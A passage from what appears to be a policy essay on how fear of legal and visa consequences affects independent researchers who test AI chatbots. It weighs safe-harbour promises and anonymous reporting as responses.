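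A frightened group might therefore publish without warning, which gives the company no time to fix the fault and loses the chance to correct errors. It might instead report privately and never publish, which would let the company ignore the finding without embarrassment, or it might not run the test at all. Nobody has measured which of these options groups choose, but the Coalition's members, who no longer want their names on a report, would probably hesitate to put them on a complaint to OpenAI or X.

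The loss would be greatest where companies most need outside help. A researcher who can test a chatbot in a language that few of its engineers read may well be a foreigner on a visa. A larger organisation could publish that person's findings under its own name, but it would take on the legal risk.

Safe harbour promises address part of the problem. A company could also promise that it won't use a good-faith private report as evidence against its sender or demand the names of the people behind it. It could still respond to the findings in public and sue over deliberate fabrication. The promise wouldn't bind governments or other companies, so a researcher worried about a visa would still need a way to report anonymously.
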